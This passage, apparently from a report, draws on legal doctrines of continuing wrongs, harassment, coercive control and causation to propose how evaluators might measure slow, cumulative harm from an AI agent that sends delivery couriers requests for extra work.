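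Ethics also limits how much exposure researchers can test. No review board should approve a trial whose aim is to exhaust couriers, and researchers who see signs of harm have to act on them. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. That was the right decision, but it means their results describe the milder version. Withdrawal trials avoid some of this difficulty, since a company that already runs an agent can randomly choose which depots stop using it first. The company would still need meaningful consent from people who depend on it for work.

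The largest gap in this evidence is about agents. Participants in the chatbot trials had agreed to take part, were paid, and could stop without losing more than a bonus. The courier agent starts every exchange, on behalf of the company that assigns the jobs. A courier may take an extra delivery because the message was persuasive or because refusing feels risky, and a chatbot trial can measure only the persuasion. Such a trial also provides little evidence about how agents affect people who never talk to them, such as a worker whose shift changes because an agent rearranged a colleague's.

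## How far back does the law look when a wrong is continuing?

Researchers choose when a trial starts and ends, but a court often hears of a harm years after it began and has to decide how much of the past to count. Anyone investigating an agent that has been running for two years faces the same decision.

A limitation period is how long an injured person has to bring a claim after a wrong. English law normally allows six years for torts, a class of civil wrongs that includes nuisance. US federal law allows only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, for complaints of discrimination at work.

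In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co., Inc.* (2007), a U.S. Supreme Court case about unequal pay, Justice Alito gave the usual reasons for such deadlines in his majority opinion. One is repose, the idea that people are entitled to stop worrying about old accusations after a certain time. Another is that evidence is lost over time. The supervisor whom Lilly Ledbetter mainly blamed had died before the trial, and Alito noted that while documents usually show what an employer did, evidence of the employer's motives can fade quickly. A short deadline also encourages both sides to settle early.

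A deadline has to run from some date, and a standing condition doesn't have an obvious one. If the clock for the neighbour's ventilation fan starts on the first night, it may run out before anyone has lost enough sleep to complain. If it starts afresh every night, it never runs out while the fan is on. For the couriers, the choice makes a large difference. A courier who has worked for two years has received 6,000 messages, and only about 1,480 of them fall within the last 180 days. (Tiring messages are not discrimination, so the American rules below would not apply to the courier agent. They are relevant for how they treat time.)

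### One environment, many acts

The leading American decision is *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002; text on FindLaw). Abner Morgan, who is Black, worked for the railway company Amtrak from August 1990 until it fired him in March 1995. He said that managers had disciplined him more harshly than other employees, refused him an apprenticeship and used racial epithets. On 27 February 1995 he filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that receives such complaints. He had to file within 300 days of the conduct he was complaining about, so the filing period reached back only to 3 May 1994 and left out more than three and a half years of his employment.

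The trial judge excluded everything before that date. Morgan had believed at the time that he was suffering discrimination, so the judge thought he should have complained then. The appeals court allowed the older events because they were "sufficiently related" to the recent ones. It relied on the continuing violation doctrine, which treats a series of related acts as one wrong, so early acts still count if a later one falls within the filing deadline. The Supreme Court rejected that approach for discrete acts but accepted a version of it for harassment.

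Morgan sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which sets a filing deadline that runs from when an "unlawful employment practice occurred". The justices therefore had to decide what the practice was and when it occurred. They agreed unanimously that a discrete act, such as a firing, a refusal to promote or a denied transfer, occurs on the day it happens and has its own filing deadline. An employee cannot claim for an act that is past its deadline, even if it is closely related to a timely one, but may still use the older act as background evidence. Morgan could claim for a suspension and a denial of training within the 300 days, but not for earlier acts of the same sort.

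Five of the nine justices thought a hostile work environment was different. Justice Thomas wrote for them that such an environment does not occur on any particular day, and that a single act of harassment may not support a claim on its own. The acts together make up one unlawful practice. If any contributing act falls within the filing period, a court may consider the whole environment, and the employer may be liable for all of it. Courts use a separate test to decide whether the acts are frequent and severe enough to create a hostile environment.

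Thomas gave two examples. In one, harassment runs from day 1 to day 400, and the employee files a charge on day 401. In the other, it runs from day 1 to day 100, nothing happens for 300 days, and one more act follows on day 401. In both cases, the employee can recover for the first 100 days if the later acts belong to the same environment, even if the employee knew by day 100 that they had grounds for a claim.

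The claim then depends on whether the acts belong together, and the majority offered little guidance on how to tell. It noted the appeals court's finding that the older and newer incidents in Morgan's case involved the same type of conduct, happened fairly often and came from the same managers, and it let that court's result stand. An act on day 401 would not bring in the earlier ones if it was unrelated to them, or if "certain intervening action by the employer" had ended the earlier environment. Thomas did not explain what kind of action would end it.

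In *Heath v. Southern University System* (2017), as summarised by Justia, a mathematics professor in New Orleans complained of harassment by a supervisor going back to 2011. A magistrate judge disregarded the older incidents, reasoning that the professor should have complained sooner. The federal appeals court held that this was wrong because, after *Morgan*, knowing about the harassment early no longer rules out a continuing violation.

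Employers keep some protection. Under a defence called laches, a court can reject a claim if the employee delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the employer. Title VII also limits back pay to the two years before the charge, even if the wrong began earlier.

### The case for a stricter limit

Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that a hostile environment is a single claim that can last for years, but she would have treated each day of it as a separate occurrence with its own deadline. Otherwise, an employee could put up with ten years of harassment and sue in the eleventh, after witnesses had disappeared and memories had faded. Under her rule, that employee could recover for only the last 180 or 300 days, or 5% or 8% of the total. The Court already treated antitrust violations and racketeering this way. A plaintiff can sue for the damage each new act causes, but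 the new act does not revive claims for older damage.

This rule suits a harm that simply adds up, because cutting off the early days removes only their share. It suits a threshold or compounding harm much less well. If the first year's messages used up a courier's capacity to recover, the last 180 days' messages may look harmless to someone who can't see the earlier ones. O'Connor's worry about fairness is also more convincing when the employer has lost its records than when it has kept them and the employee never had any.

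### When each pay cheque repeats an old decision

Five years later, Ledbetter's case tested how broadly *Morgan* applied. She worked at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama from 1979 to 1998. As an area manager, she at first earned about as much as men doing similar work, but her pay fell behind over a series of annual reviews. By the end of 1997 she earned $3,727 a month, while the 15 male area managers earned between $4,286 and $5,236. A jury found that Goodyear had paid her less because of her sex.

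The U.S. Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Ledbetter had complained too late. It held that each decision about a raise was a discrete act with its own 180-day deadline for complaining. The later pay cheques only carried out those decisions, and Ledbetter did not argue that anyone had intentionally discriminated against her during the last 180 days. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that "current effects alone cannot breathe life into prior, uncharged discrimination". He objected that the dissenters' view would let an employee challenge a 20-year-old decision she had known about all along, because it still affected her current pay.

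Justice Ginsburg replied for the dissenters that pay discrimination of this kind resembles a hostile environment more than a firing. Employees know at once when they lose a job, but they may not realize that their raise is smaller than a colleague's, especially when the employer keeps salaries confidential, as Goodyear did. If two employees start at the same salary and one gets raises of 3% a year while the other gets 5%, no single year's difference seems worth a lawsuit, but after ten years the second earns 21% more. Under the majority's rule, the first could challenge only the latest two-point difference.

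The National Women's Law Center's *Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009* (2009) adds that the decision gave employers a reason to conceal discrimination for 180 days, after which they could keep profiting from it. The centre is an advocacy group, but the incentive follows from the rule.

Congress reversed the rule in January 2009. Grossman's *The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009* (2009) recounts that President Bush had said he would not sign such a law and it became the first bill President Obama signed. Under the text in the EEOC's *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009* (2009), an unlawful practice occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory pay decision, when an employee becomes subject to it, and each time the employer pays wages that result from it. Back pay is still limited to two years. The Act deals with pay and does not mention firings or promotions.

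The courier agent could lead to the same dispute. The company made one decision, to switch the agent on with certain settings, and every message since has carried out that decision. Under Alito's reasoning, the decision would be the wrong and the messages its effects, while under the approach Congress took, each message would be a new wrong.

### Starting the clock at discovery

The discovery rule starts the limitation period when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. It would deal directly with hidden salaries, but the Supreme Court left open, in both *Morgan* and *Ledbetter*, whether it applies to Title VII claims. The rule helps people who learn of the injury late, even if the conduct has already ended, while the continuing violation doctrine helps people who knew early on but whose treatment continued.

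The table shows the difference for a courier who received messages from day 1 to day 730. It assumes a 180-day deadline and a court ruling that the messages were unlawful.

| How the court treats the messages | Courier learns the cause on day 300 and complains on day 730 | Courier learns the cause on day 900 and complains on day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One decision on day 1, with lasting effects | Nothing counts | Nothing counts |
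| A separate wrong each time | Messages since day 550 count (about a quarter) | Nothing counts |
| A separate wrong each time, with a discovery rule | Messages since day 550 count (about a quarter) | All messages count |
| One continuing wrong | All messages count | Nothing counts |

The victims of a harm like the couriers' may never discover it, though, because no courier can tell from their own exhaustion that the overall rate has risen. Only the company has the data to see that. The date when the company could have known is therefore more useful for evaluation.

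### Oil on the shore

On 20 December 2011 a flowline ruptured at the Bonga oil field, about 120 kilometres off Nigeria, and at least 40,000 barrels of crude oil leaked into the sea over about six hours. Two Nigerian landowners, Mr Jalla and Mr Chujor, sued companies in the Shell group for private nuisance, undue interference with the use and enjoyment of land. According to FTB Chambers' *Shell v Jalla*, they asked in April 2018 to change one of the companies they were suing. By then the six-year limit for suing had run out. They argued that oil was still on their land and that a new claim arose each day it remained. Shell denied that the oil had reached the shore, but the judges assumed it had so that they could decide whether the claim was too late.

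In *Jalla and another v Shell International Trading and Shipping Co Ltd* (2023), all five UK Supreme Court judges rejected the landowners' argument that an oil leak was a continuing nuisance for as long as the oil stayed on their land. Lord Burrows held that a nuisance continues only while repeated activity, or an ongoing state of affairs for which the defendant is responsible, keeps interfering with the land from outside. Smoke, noise and smells that arrive day after day qualify, but a six-hour leak does not. If lingering damage were enough, a landowner whose fields flooded on day 1 would have a fresh claim on day 1,000 if the water was still there, and the limitation period would not end until someone restored the land.

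Burrows contrasted the spill with an earlier case about a tree whose roots drew water from a neighbour's land. The tree was alive and still drawing water, so its owner was responsible for something ongoing.

### A breach that dates back to its first act

International law has an explicit rule for a wrong made up of many acts. It appears in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles apply to states, not companies, but the commentary in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) addresses the same problems of timing.

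Article 14 distinguishes completed acts from continuing ones. A completed breach occurs when the state performs the act, "even if its effects continue". For example, a breach by torture ends when the torture stops, even though the victim still suffers. A continuing breach lasts as long as the wrongful conduct does, so a state that unlawfully occupies an embassy is in breach until it leaves. A failure to prevent something can also continue. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration over cross-border air pollution, the breach lasted as long as the pollution did.

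Article 15 covers composite breaches, such as apartheid and genocide, in which a state breaks a rule through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs once there have been enough acts to constitute the wrong. It then dates back to the first act in the series and lasts for as long as the acts continue. Suppose a rule forbade an agent to send a courier more than 2,000 requests for extra work in a year. A courier who received 250 a month would have no claim for the first eight months. Once the 2,001st request arrived, the breach would include every request since the first.

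The majority in *Morgan* reached much the same result for harassment. But Article 15 applies only if a rule already covers the acts taken together. Without such a rule, acts that are individually permissible remain so, however many there are.

The commentary also distinguishes a composite wrong from a single wrong that takes a pattern to prove. One act of racial discrimination by a state is wrongful in itself, but a court may need to see a series of similar decisions to tell that any of them was discriminatory. Similarly, if an agent gave women worse shifts because they were women, each biased assignment would be wrong, and a long log would help to prove it. With the courier agent, however, a long log is necessary because the repetition is part of the wrong.

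### How long to keep the logs

An evaluator can look back only as far as the records go. If the delivery company deletes its messages after 180 days, the evaluator is in effect limited to the period O'Connor's rule would allow, even if a court would apply a different rule.

The company should instead keep the record of a courier's first exposure until the courier has had time to suffer harm, notice it and complain. If exposure lasts for a time *E*, harm can take a further *H* to appear, and people then have *C* to complain, the company must keep the first record for at least

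*E* + *H* + *C*

With two years of exposure, six months for the exhaustion to appear and six months to complain, the total is three years, far longer than any of the chatbot trials lasted. *E* keeps growing while the agent is in use, so any fixed deletion date will eventually be too early.

A year's 30 million messages, at one kilobyte each, take up 30 gigabytes, so storage is not much of an obstacle. Privacy is a better reason to delete them, because a three-year record of how each courier responds to pressure would also help the company apply more of it. The company could reduce that risk by keeping one copy of each standard message and weekly counts of how often each courier received it and agreed. The counts would preserve dose and exposure but lose the order of events within a week.

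The company should also keep the agent's instructions and settings. Alito's point about motives applies to agents too, since the messages show what the agent sent but not what the company told it to maximise. Exhaustion figures from before the agent was deployed are just as important, because nobody can collect them afterwards.

### After the agent stops

An evaluator can apply the distinction in *Jalla* by checking whether the harm stops when the agent stops. If exhaustion falls back to 10% soon after the company switches the agent off, the messages were like smoke, and stopping them was the remedy. If couriers keep taking the extra job out of habit, the messages were more like the oil, and the company still has to repair the harm.

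The agent may also leave behind something like the tree. Over two years, it might have persuaded managers to adopt a standard route that assumes one more delivery per shift. After the messages end, the company still controls the route and can change it. An evaluator who recorded only whether the agent was running would mistake the route's continuing effect for a lasting change in the couriers.

Judges use the distinction between a continuing wrong and a completed wrong with lasting effects to decide when the time limit for a claim starts. An evaluator should count the harm in both cases and use the distinction to choose a remedy. Even in law, a completed wrong can lead to more compensation if its effects last longer, because their duration is relevant to the amount, according to the United Nations commentary.

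### Whether an update starts a new run

When a company replaces the model behind an agent, rewrites its instructions or changes its settings, someone has to decide whether the messages before and after the update belong to one run. Evaluating each version separately makes a slow harm easy to miss. If the company updates the agent every six weeks and exhaustion takes three months to develop, no version will run long enough to cause it alone.

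The factors in *Morgan* apply fairly well to AI agents. An evaluator can ask whether the messages are of the same type, arrive about as often and come from the same source. The "same managers" correspond to the company that sets the agent's goal, not to the model that words the messages. A courier who gets 12 similar requests a shift before and after a model update is under the same pressure throughout. A pause doesn't end the series by itself, as Thomas's example of a 300-day gap shows.

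An update should count as an intervening action if the company made it to reduce the pressure and can show that the pressure fell, for instance from 12 requests a shift to two. A later return to 12 would then begin a new run. This test goes beyond *Morgan*, in which the justices were thinking of human managers and did not define "intervening action." The people who release the updates should not decide whether an update counts, because they benefit when a new run begins. Evaluators should still keep figures for each version as well as the total, because the total alone would not show which version did the damage.

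### Do evaluators need a cut-off?

One objection is that limitation rules are a poor model for evaluation. They exist to protect defendants from the indefinite threat of a lawsuit and from an unfair trial, and an evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent is harmful has no duty to provide either protection. On this view, the evaluator should use all the available data.

The objection is right about repose, since a company has no right to have its old harms left out of a study. But old evidence can mislead evaluators as easily as juries. Couriers asked in year three how tired they were in year one will partly guess, and drop-out and a shifting baseline become bigger problems over time. An evaluator who can start the count anywhere may also pick the worst stretch, which risks a false alarm just as picking the worst of many outcomes does. Evaluators can avoid this by starting the count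 at the first exposure and testing the whole period once.

Some evidence about an agent, however, need not be lost over time. Ledbetter's supervisor could not testify after his death, but a company that keeps an old model and its instructions can run it on the same inputs years later. That weakens the argument for short deadlines, at least for companies that control their own models. If a company rents its model, the developer may have withdrawn it.

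Fairness matters again once an evaluation has consequences. If a regulator can use the findings to fine the delivery company or make it withdraw the agent, the company should know in advance how far back the evaluator will look, so it can keep the records it would need to respond. The regulator could also treat the case as Title VII treats harassment, using the whole history to decide whether there was a wrong but only the last two years to decide how much lost pay the company owes.

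## When do small acts add up to one wrong?

The timing rule in *Morgan* determines which acts a court may consider. To decide whether those acts together are bad enough to be unlawful, American courts use a separate test from the US Supreme Court's *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993).

### Severe or pervasive

Teresa Harris worked as a manager at an equipment rental company from April 1985 to October 1987. Its president, Charles Hardy, often insulted her in front of colleagues because she was a woman, suggested they go to a hotel to negotiate her raise, and asked her and other women to take coins from his front pocket. When she complained in August 1987, he apologised and promised to stop. He started again in September, and she quit on 1 October.

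The trial court called it a close case but ruled against her, partly because it did not expect Hardy's conduct to seriously affect her psychological well-being. All nine justices held that this was the wrong test. Justice O'Connor wrote that Title VII "comes into play before the harassing conduct leads to a nervous breakdown". An employer breaks the law when discriminatory conduct is "severe or pervasive" enough to change the victim's working conditions and create an abusive environment. The "or" matters for slow harms because conduct can be pervasive even if no part of it is severe.

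The test is both objective and subjective. A reasonable person would have to find the environment hostile or abusive, and the victim must have found it so too. A court looks at all the circumstances, including how frequent and severe the conduct was, whether it was threatening or humiliating or merely offensive, and whether it unreasonably interfered with the employee's work. Psychological harm is relevant, but no single factor is essential. A petty slight or a remark that merely offends someone does not change their working conditions enough to count.

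Justice Scalia joined the opinion but complained that it left juries "virtually unguided" because it did not specify how much of each factor was necessary, though he thought that specifying this was impossible. He wrote that requiring interference with work would give more guidance, but he found no basis for that in the statute. Justice Ginsburg wanted interference with work to be the main question. In her view, an employee need not show a fall in productivity, only that a reasonable person would have found the job harder to do.

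By analogy, the courier agent's messages are far from severe, but at 12 a shift they are pervasive. A courier who welcomes the extra income would fail the subjective half of the test. One who dreads each message might pass that half and still fail the objective one.

### Courses of conduct in English law

In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* forbids harassment only when it forms a "course of conduct", which for a single victim means conduct on at least two occasions. The person responsible must know that the conduct amounts to harassment, or a reasonable person with the same information must think that it does. A breach is both a crime and grounds for a civil claim.

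Craven (2011), in *Case Law*, discusses *Iqbal v Dean Manson Solicitors*, in which a law firm had sent three hostile letters to a former employee who was now acting for a client against it. Lord Justice Rix held that the course of conduct must amount to harassment, but the individual acts need not. Walking past someone's door, or phoning and hanging up, may be neutral once but harassment when a stalker does it repeatedly. Rix did not need this principle to let the claim proceed, because he thought each of the three letters was arguably harassment by itself.

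English judges also filter out minor annoyances. In *Worthington & Anor v Metropolitan Housing Trust Ltd* (2018), a Court of Appeal case about a landlord's treatment of two tenants, Lord Justice Kitchin restated the usual test that conduct must be "oppressive and unacceptable" and grave enough to justify criminal liability. Unattractive or even unreasonable conduct is not enough.

Companies cannot escape the Act by automating their letters. Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009) recounts that Mrs Ferguson moved her gas supply from British Gas to a competitor in May 2006. For about six months from August, British Gas kept sending her bills and threats to disconnect her gas, take her to court and report her to credit agencies. British Gas argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. In *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, Lord Justice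 Jacob replied that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer", and that a real person would read the threats. The court only refused to dismiss her claim before trial, so it did not decide whether British Gas had harassed her.

The delivery company could not blame its agent either, but polite offers of work are much milder than threats, and a court would probably treat them as ordinary annoyances. The reference to "the same information" is more useful to an evaluator. Only the company can see the overall rate of exhaustion, so a reasonable person with its records might recognise a harm that no courier could. However, this standard favours a company that never measures exhaustion, because there is then less information to judge the company by. Evaluators should therefore also ask what the company could easily have found out.

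### From violent incidents to patterns

Parliament went further in the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which made it a crime to engage "repeatedly or continuously" in controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative. The offence requires that the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim and that the offender knows or ought to know it will. A serious effect means either that the victim fears violence on at least two occasions or that serious alarm or distress substantially disrupts the victim's daily life. For the second kind of effect, defendants have a defence if they believed they were acting in the victim's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable.

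The Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* (2021) explains the reason for the change. Police and prosecutors had tended to follow a "violent incident model", treating each assault as a separate event, which could hide the control that connected the assaults. Existing offences also covered physical abuse better than non-physical abuse. In *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) warns prosecutors that the conduct may seem innocent if they consider each incident in isolation. It asks them to weigh the cumulative effect of the acts, which need not all be of the same kind. Prosecutors can generally include an incident in the pattern even after an earlier decision not to prosecute it.

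Proving the pattern was difficult. Police recorded 24,856 coercive control offences in 2019/20, up from 4,246 in 2016/17, but the share that led to a charge fell from 11% in 2017/18 to 6% in 2018/19. Charge rates for many other crimes were falling too. In 2018/19, police closed 85% of cases because of evidential difficulties, which included victims withdrawing. An officer quoted by the Home Office said that a statement about an assault describes an event, whereas a statement about coercive control tells a story, which is "always going to be much more difficult". In one case, police recorded coercive control but investigated only the attempted assault that had prompted the call, and dismissed much of the woman's account of the rest as one person's word against another's.

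Coercive control charges rose from 198 in 2016 to 4,955 in 2024, according to the CPS's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*. But most reports still do not lead to a charge. West Midlands Police recorded 4,316 completed offences in 2025, of which 191 (4%) had led to a charge or summons, compared with 1% of those recorded in 2022.

Researchers whom the Home Office cites also blamed the need to prove a serious effect, and some suggested following Scotland. Scotland's 2018 Act requires prosecutors to prove only that a reasonable person would consider the behaviour likely to harm the victim, not that it did. Another criticism is that the English offence is vague and so leaves too much to individual officers. Solicitors Journal's *Coercive and controlling behaviour* similarly says it is difficult to identify the "tipping-point" at which behaviour in a relationship becomes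 criminal.

When an AI agent sends the messages and the company keeps its logs, nobody has to reconstruct them from memory or decide whose account to believe. But it is no easier to prove how the messages affected a person.

### What the statutes count

Legislators have used several different wordings for accumulated or repeated harm. In each law, the repetition satisfies one condition and leaves others to prove.

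| Law | What may accumulate | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* | Conduct on two or more occasions | Together the acts amount to harassment, and the person responsible knows or ought to know it |
| *Serious Crime Act 2015* | Behaviour that occurs "repeatedly or continuously" | A close relationship, a serious effect, and an offender who knows or ought to know of that effect |
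| EU AI Act, recital 29 | Harm "accumulated over time" | A manipulative or deceptive technique, or exploitation of a vulnerability |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Harm from content sent repeatedly, by one person or by several | Content and a service of the kinds that the Act regulates |

The AI Act mentions accumulated harm only in a recital, which guides how courts read the ban but is not itself a rule. The ban, in Article 5, applies only to practices that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A year of exhaustion might meet that condition if courts follow the recital, but the courier agent's truthful offers would probably not count as a manipulative technique.

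The Online Safety Act deals mainly with social media and search services, so it probably would not cover an employer's messages to its couriers. But under its wording, harm can come from messages that different people send, even if each person sends only one.

### Small contributions from several sources

In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), an English court considered whether noise from separate sources could together be a nuisance. Two rival businesses near the plaintiff's house played organ music for their customers. One of the owners, Mellish, argued that two rights cannot make a wrong, so each should answer only for his own noise. Mr Justice Chitty disagreed, holding that if two people each know what the other is doing, and their acts together amount to a nuisance, a court can act against both. He ordered each to limit his own share of the noise.

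Suppose a courier works for three delivery companies, and each company's agent sends four messages a shift. Each company could truthfully report that it sends a third as many messages as the agent in the original example, yet the courier still receives twelve. Chitty's reasoning would apply if the companies knew about one another's messages. If they did not, it offers less help, although a company could ask its couriers where else they work. (How much each company should pay is a separate problem of apportioning damage.)

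A source can also add to an existing background. In *Rushmer v Polsue and Alfieri Limited* (1906), the court accepted that residents of a noisy district must put up with more noise than others, but held that a new noise could still be a nuisance if it added enough. Similarly, long hours elsewhere in the delivery business would not excuse an agent that made hours substantially longer.

Philosophers have asked whether an act can be wrong if nobody can feel its effect. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that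 the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) places the wrong in the individual act instead. If someone asked a victim after each press how much it hurt, the answer would start at "not at all" and end at "severely", so it would have to change after some press. Each torturer therefore risks causing that change, and each press has an expected harm even if most presses do nothing. Julia Nefsky objected in the same year that pain may have no such sharp boundaries. A victim could give a different answer after one press even if the pain had not got worse.

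An evaluator can judge the original courier agent without settling this dispute. One company sends all 3,000 messages a year, like a torturer who turns the same switch a thousand times, so it cannot claim that its contribution is tiny. The dispute matters more with three companies. Kagan's approach at least gives a figure for the risk, which is that the average message has a 1 in 37,500 chance of causing a case of exhaustion, whoever sends it. But this is only an average, and if exhaustion has a threshold, one company could halve its messages without preventing any cases.

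### A scoring guide for trajectories

Evaluators could turn these legal tests into a guide for scoring a whole trajectory. They would first decide which messages are related and therefore belong to the trajectory. For messages from one company, they can apply the *Morgan* factors of type, frequency and source. An evaluator who wants to know a courier's total exposure should do a second count that includes similar messages from other companies. Raters then score the related messages on four factors.

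| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once or twice | Up to weekly | Daily | Several times a day |
| Intensity | Neutral information | Polite suggestion | Bonus, guilt or urgency | Threat or deception |
| Difficulty of refusing | One step stops all messages | The person must ignore or decline each one, at no cost | Refusing may have a cost | Refusing is impossible or brings a penalty |
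| Interference with the person's aims | None | Occasional delay | Regular loss of something the person wants, such as rest | The person gives up an important aim |

A simple total would let a very frequent but harmless message outscore a rare threat. A rule closer to "severe or pervasive" would flag a trajectory if frequency or intensity is at least 2, interference is at least 2, and difficulty of refusing is at least 1. This rule always requires interference. Scalia thought such a requirement would give clearer guidance but found no basis for it in Title VII. Evaluators can adopt it because no statute binds them. The threshold for difficulty of refusing is low because saying no twelve times a shift can be tiring, even when each refusal carries no penalty.

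| Trajectory | Frequency | Intensity | Difficulty of refusing | Interference | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers to a courier who wants to finish on time | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| The same offers to a courier who wants more hours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| A daily weather warning | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| One threat to cut a courier's shifts | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The same messages are flagged for one courier and not for another, because whether they interfere depends on what each courier wants. Evaluators should ask couriers what they want before the agent starts, because a year of messages may change what couriers consider normal.

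*Harris* requires the victim to perceive the abuse. An evaluator should not adopt this requirement because, as the CPS notes, people under coercive control may not recognise it as abuse. Evaluators can record the couriers' own views beside the raters' scores and investigate where the two differ.

A flag is a reason to measure exhaustion, but it doesn't prove that the agent caused it. The scale is also too coarse to guide small adjustments. Cutting the messages from twelve a shift to six would halve the exposure but leave the frequency score at 3.

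### When raters disagree

Scalia's complaint about unguided juries applies equally to raters. Two people may read the same year of messages and disagree about whether a courier lost rest regularly or occasionally. Measuring how often raters agree can mislead when flags are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 trajectories, but only five of those are the same. Their overall agreement is still 90%, because they also agree on the 85 that neither flags.

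Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the raters flagged trajectories independently, each at their usual rate. Here *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so κ is only 0.44, which researchers commonly call moderate. Calculating κ separately for each factor would show which descriptions need clearer wording.

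Using more raters helps too. If *r* is the correlation between any two raters' verdicts, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The two raters' verdicts also correlate at 0.44, so the average of five such raters would have a reliability of about 0.80. Averaging reduces random disagreement but not a bias the raters share. Five office workers might agree perfectly and still misjudge how hard it is for a courier to refuse a job, so some raters should be couriers.

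### When hindsight supplies the plan

Someone who knows that a courier collapsed in December may read the messages from March as the start of a campaign. Even where the law does not require a plan, people tend to look for one. Under the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, offenders need not have known the effect of their behaviour if they ought to have known it, yet the government's *Statutory guidance* describes the offence as "an intentional pattern of behaviour". In the courier's case, the delivery company may have set its agent to fill orders quickly without anyone thinking about fatigue.

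Blind rating is the best protection. Raters should not know which couriers became exhausted or, where possible, whether an agent or a human dispatcher wrote the messages. They should also score the record one month at a time, committing to each score before they see the next month. Their scores then reflect what an attentive observer could have noticed at the time, which is also fairer to the company.

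Blinding may fail if a courier's replies mention being tired. Evaluators can remove those replies, but then they lose evidence about how hard it was to refuse. They can also leave the replies in, ask the raters to guess which couriers became exhausted, and check whether the guesses are better than chance. If they are, evaluators can't tell whether high scores reflect the agent's behaviour or the raters' knowledge of the outcome.

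### When the record is simply long

A year of anyone's messages would include some that look bad. If raters find 1% of ordinary work messages slightly pushy, a courier's 3,000 messages will include about 30 pushy ones, enough to fill a page with incriminating quotations. Requiring interference before calling the messages a wrong helps, because 30 clumsy phrases do not by themselves deprive anyone of rest. But a rater who reads enough messages may also start to see interference where there is none.

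The stronger reply is to score matched control trajectories, which are records of the same length from couriers who worked similar hours in similar districts and seasons but did not receive the agent's messages. Blind raters score both sets, and the evaluator compares how often they flag trajectories in each set. If raters flag 30% of the agent's trajectories and 25% of the controls, most of the flags would probably have occurred without the agent, and only the five-point difference counts against it.

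The human dispatchers used as controls may also press couriers to take extra work. If the agent scores the same as the dispatchers, it is no worse than they are, but both may be exhausting couriers. A second set of controls, from depots where couriers receive only essential instructions, would help to show whether this is happening.

Detecting a difference between 25% and 30% would take about 1,250 trajectories in each group, by the same formula as for the courier trial. A rater who spent ten seconds on each message would need more than eight hours to read one courier's messages for the full year. Since most messages are near-copies, raters could read each distinct message once, beside a calendar showing when it arrived and how the courier replied.

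## How do courts decide that a slow cause did the damage?

Even if a court treated a year of messages as one wrong, a courier would still have to prove that the messages caused the exhaustion. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In a civil case, the claimant has to show a probability above 50% that it would not have. The test works well for single acts. If a van driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, it is clear that the leg would not have broken otherwise.

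The but-for test works badly for slow harms. Removing any one of the 3,000 messages a courier received would leave the courier just as tired, so no single message passes the test, even if all of them together would. A court can avoid this problem by testing the whole year's messages at once. But one courier in ten would have become exhausted in a given quarter anyway, and a doctor cannot tell those couriers from the ones the messages exhausted.

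Judges faced both difficulties in cases about industrial disease and dangerous drugs, and they relaxed or replaced the but-for test in several ways. Their rules cover only the cause of the harm, so a claimant must also prove that the defendant did something wrong. That would be hard to prove against an agent that sends truthful offers of work.

### Dust from two sources

Mr Wardlaw worked for eight years in a steel foundry, breathed in silica dust and developed pneumoconiosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Much of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and nobody then knew how to prevent it. The rest came from grinders whose dust-extraction system his employer had failed to keep clear. In *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that he only had to show that the grinder dust had made a material contribution to his disease, meaning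 more than a negligible one. A later House of Lords judgment, *McGhee v National Coal Board*, says that the grinder dust was not enough to cause the disease by itself.

The material contribution rule helps a claimant who can prove that the wrongful share of the exposure was more than trivial but not how large it was. It suits diseases that get worse with every dose. *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for' test* (Foster, 2023) argues that the rule is not really an exception to the ordinary "but for" test. That is plausible for pneumoconiosis, since Wardlaw's disease would have been milder without the grinders' dust, which makes that dust a "but for" cause of part of his harm.

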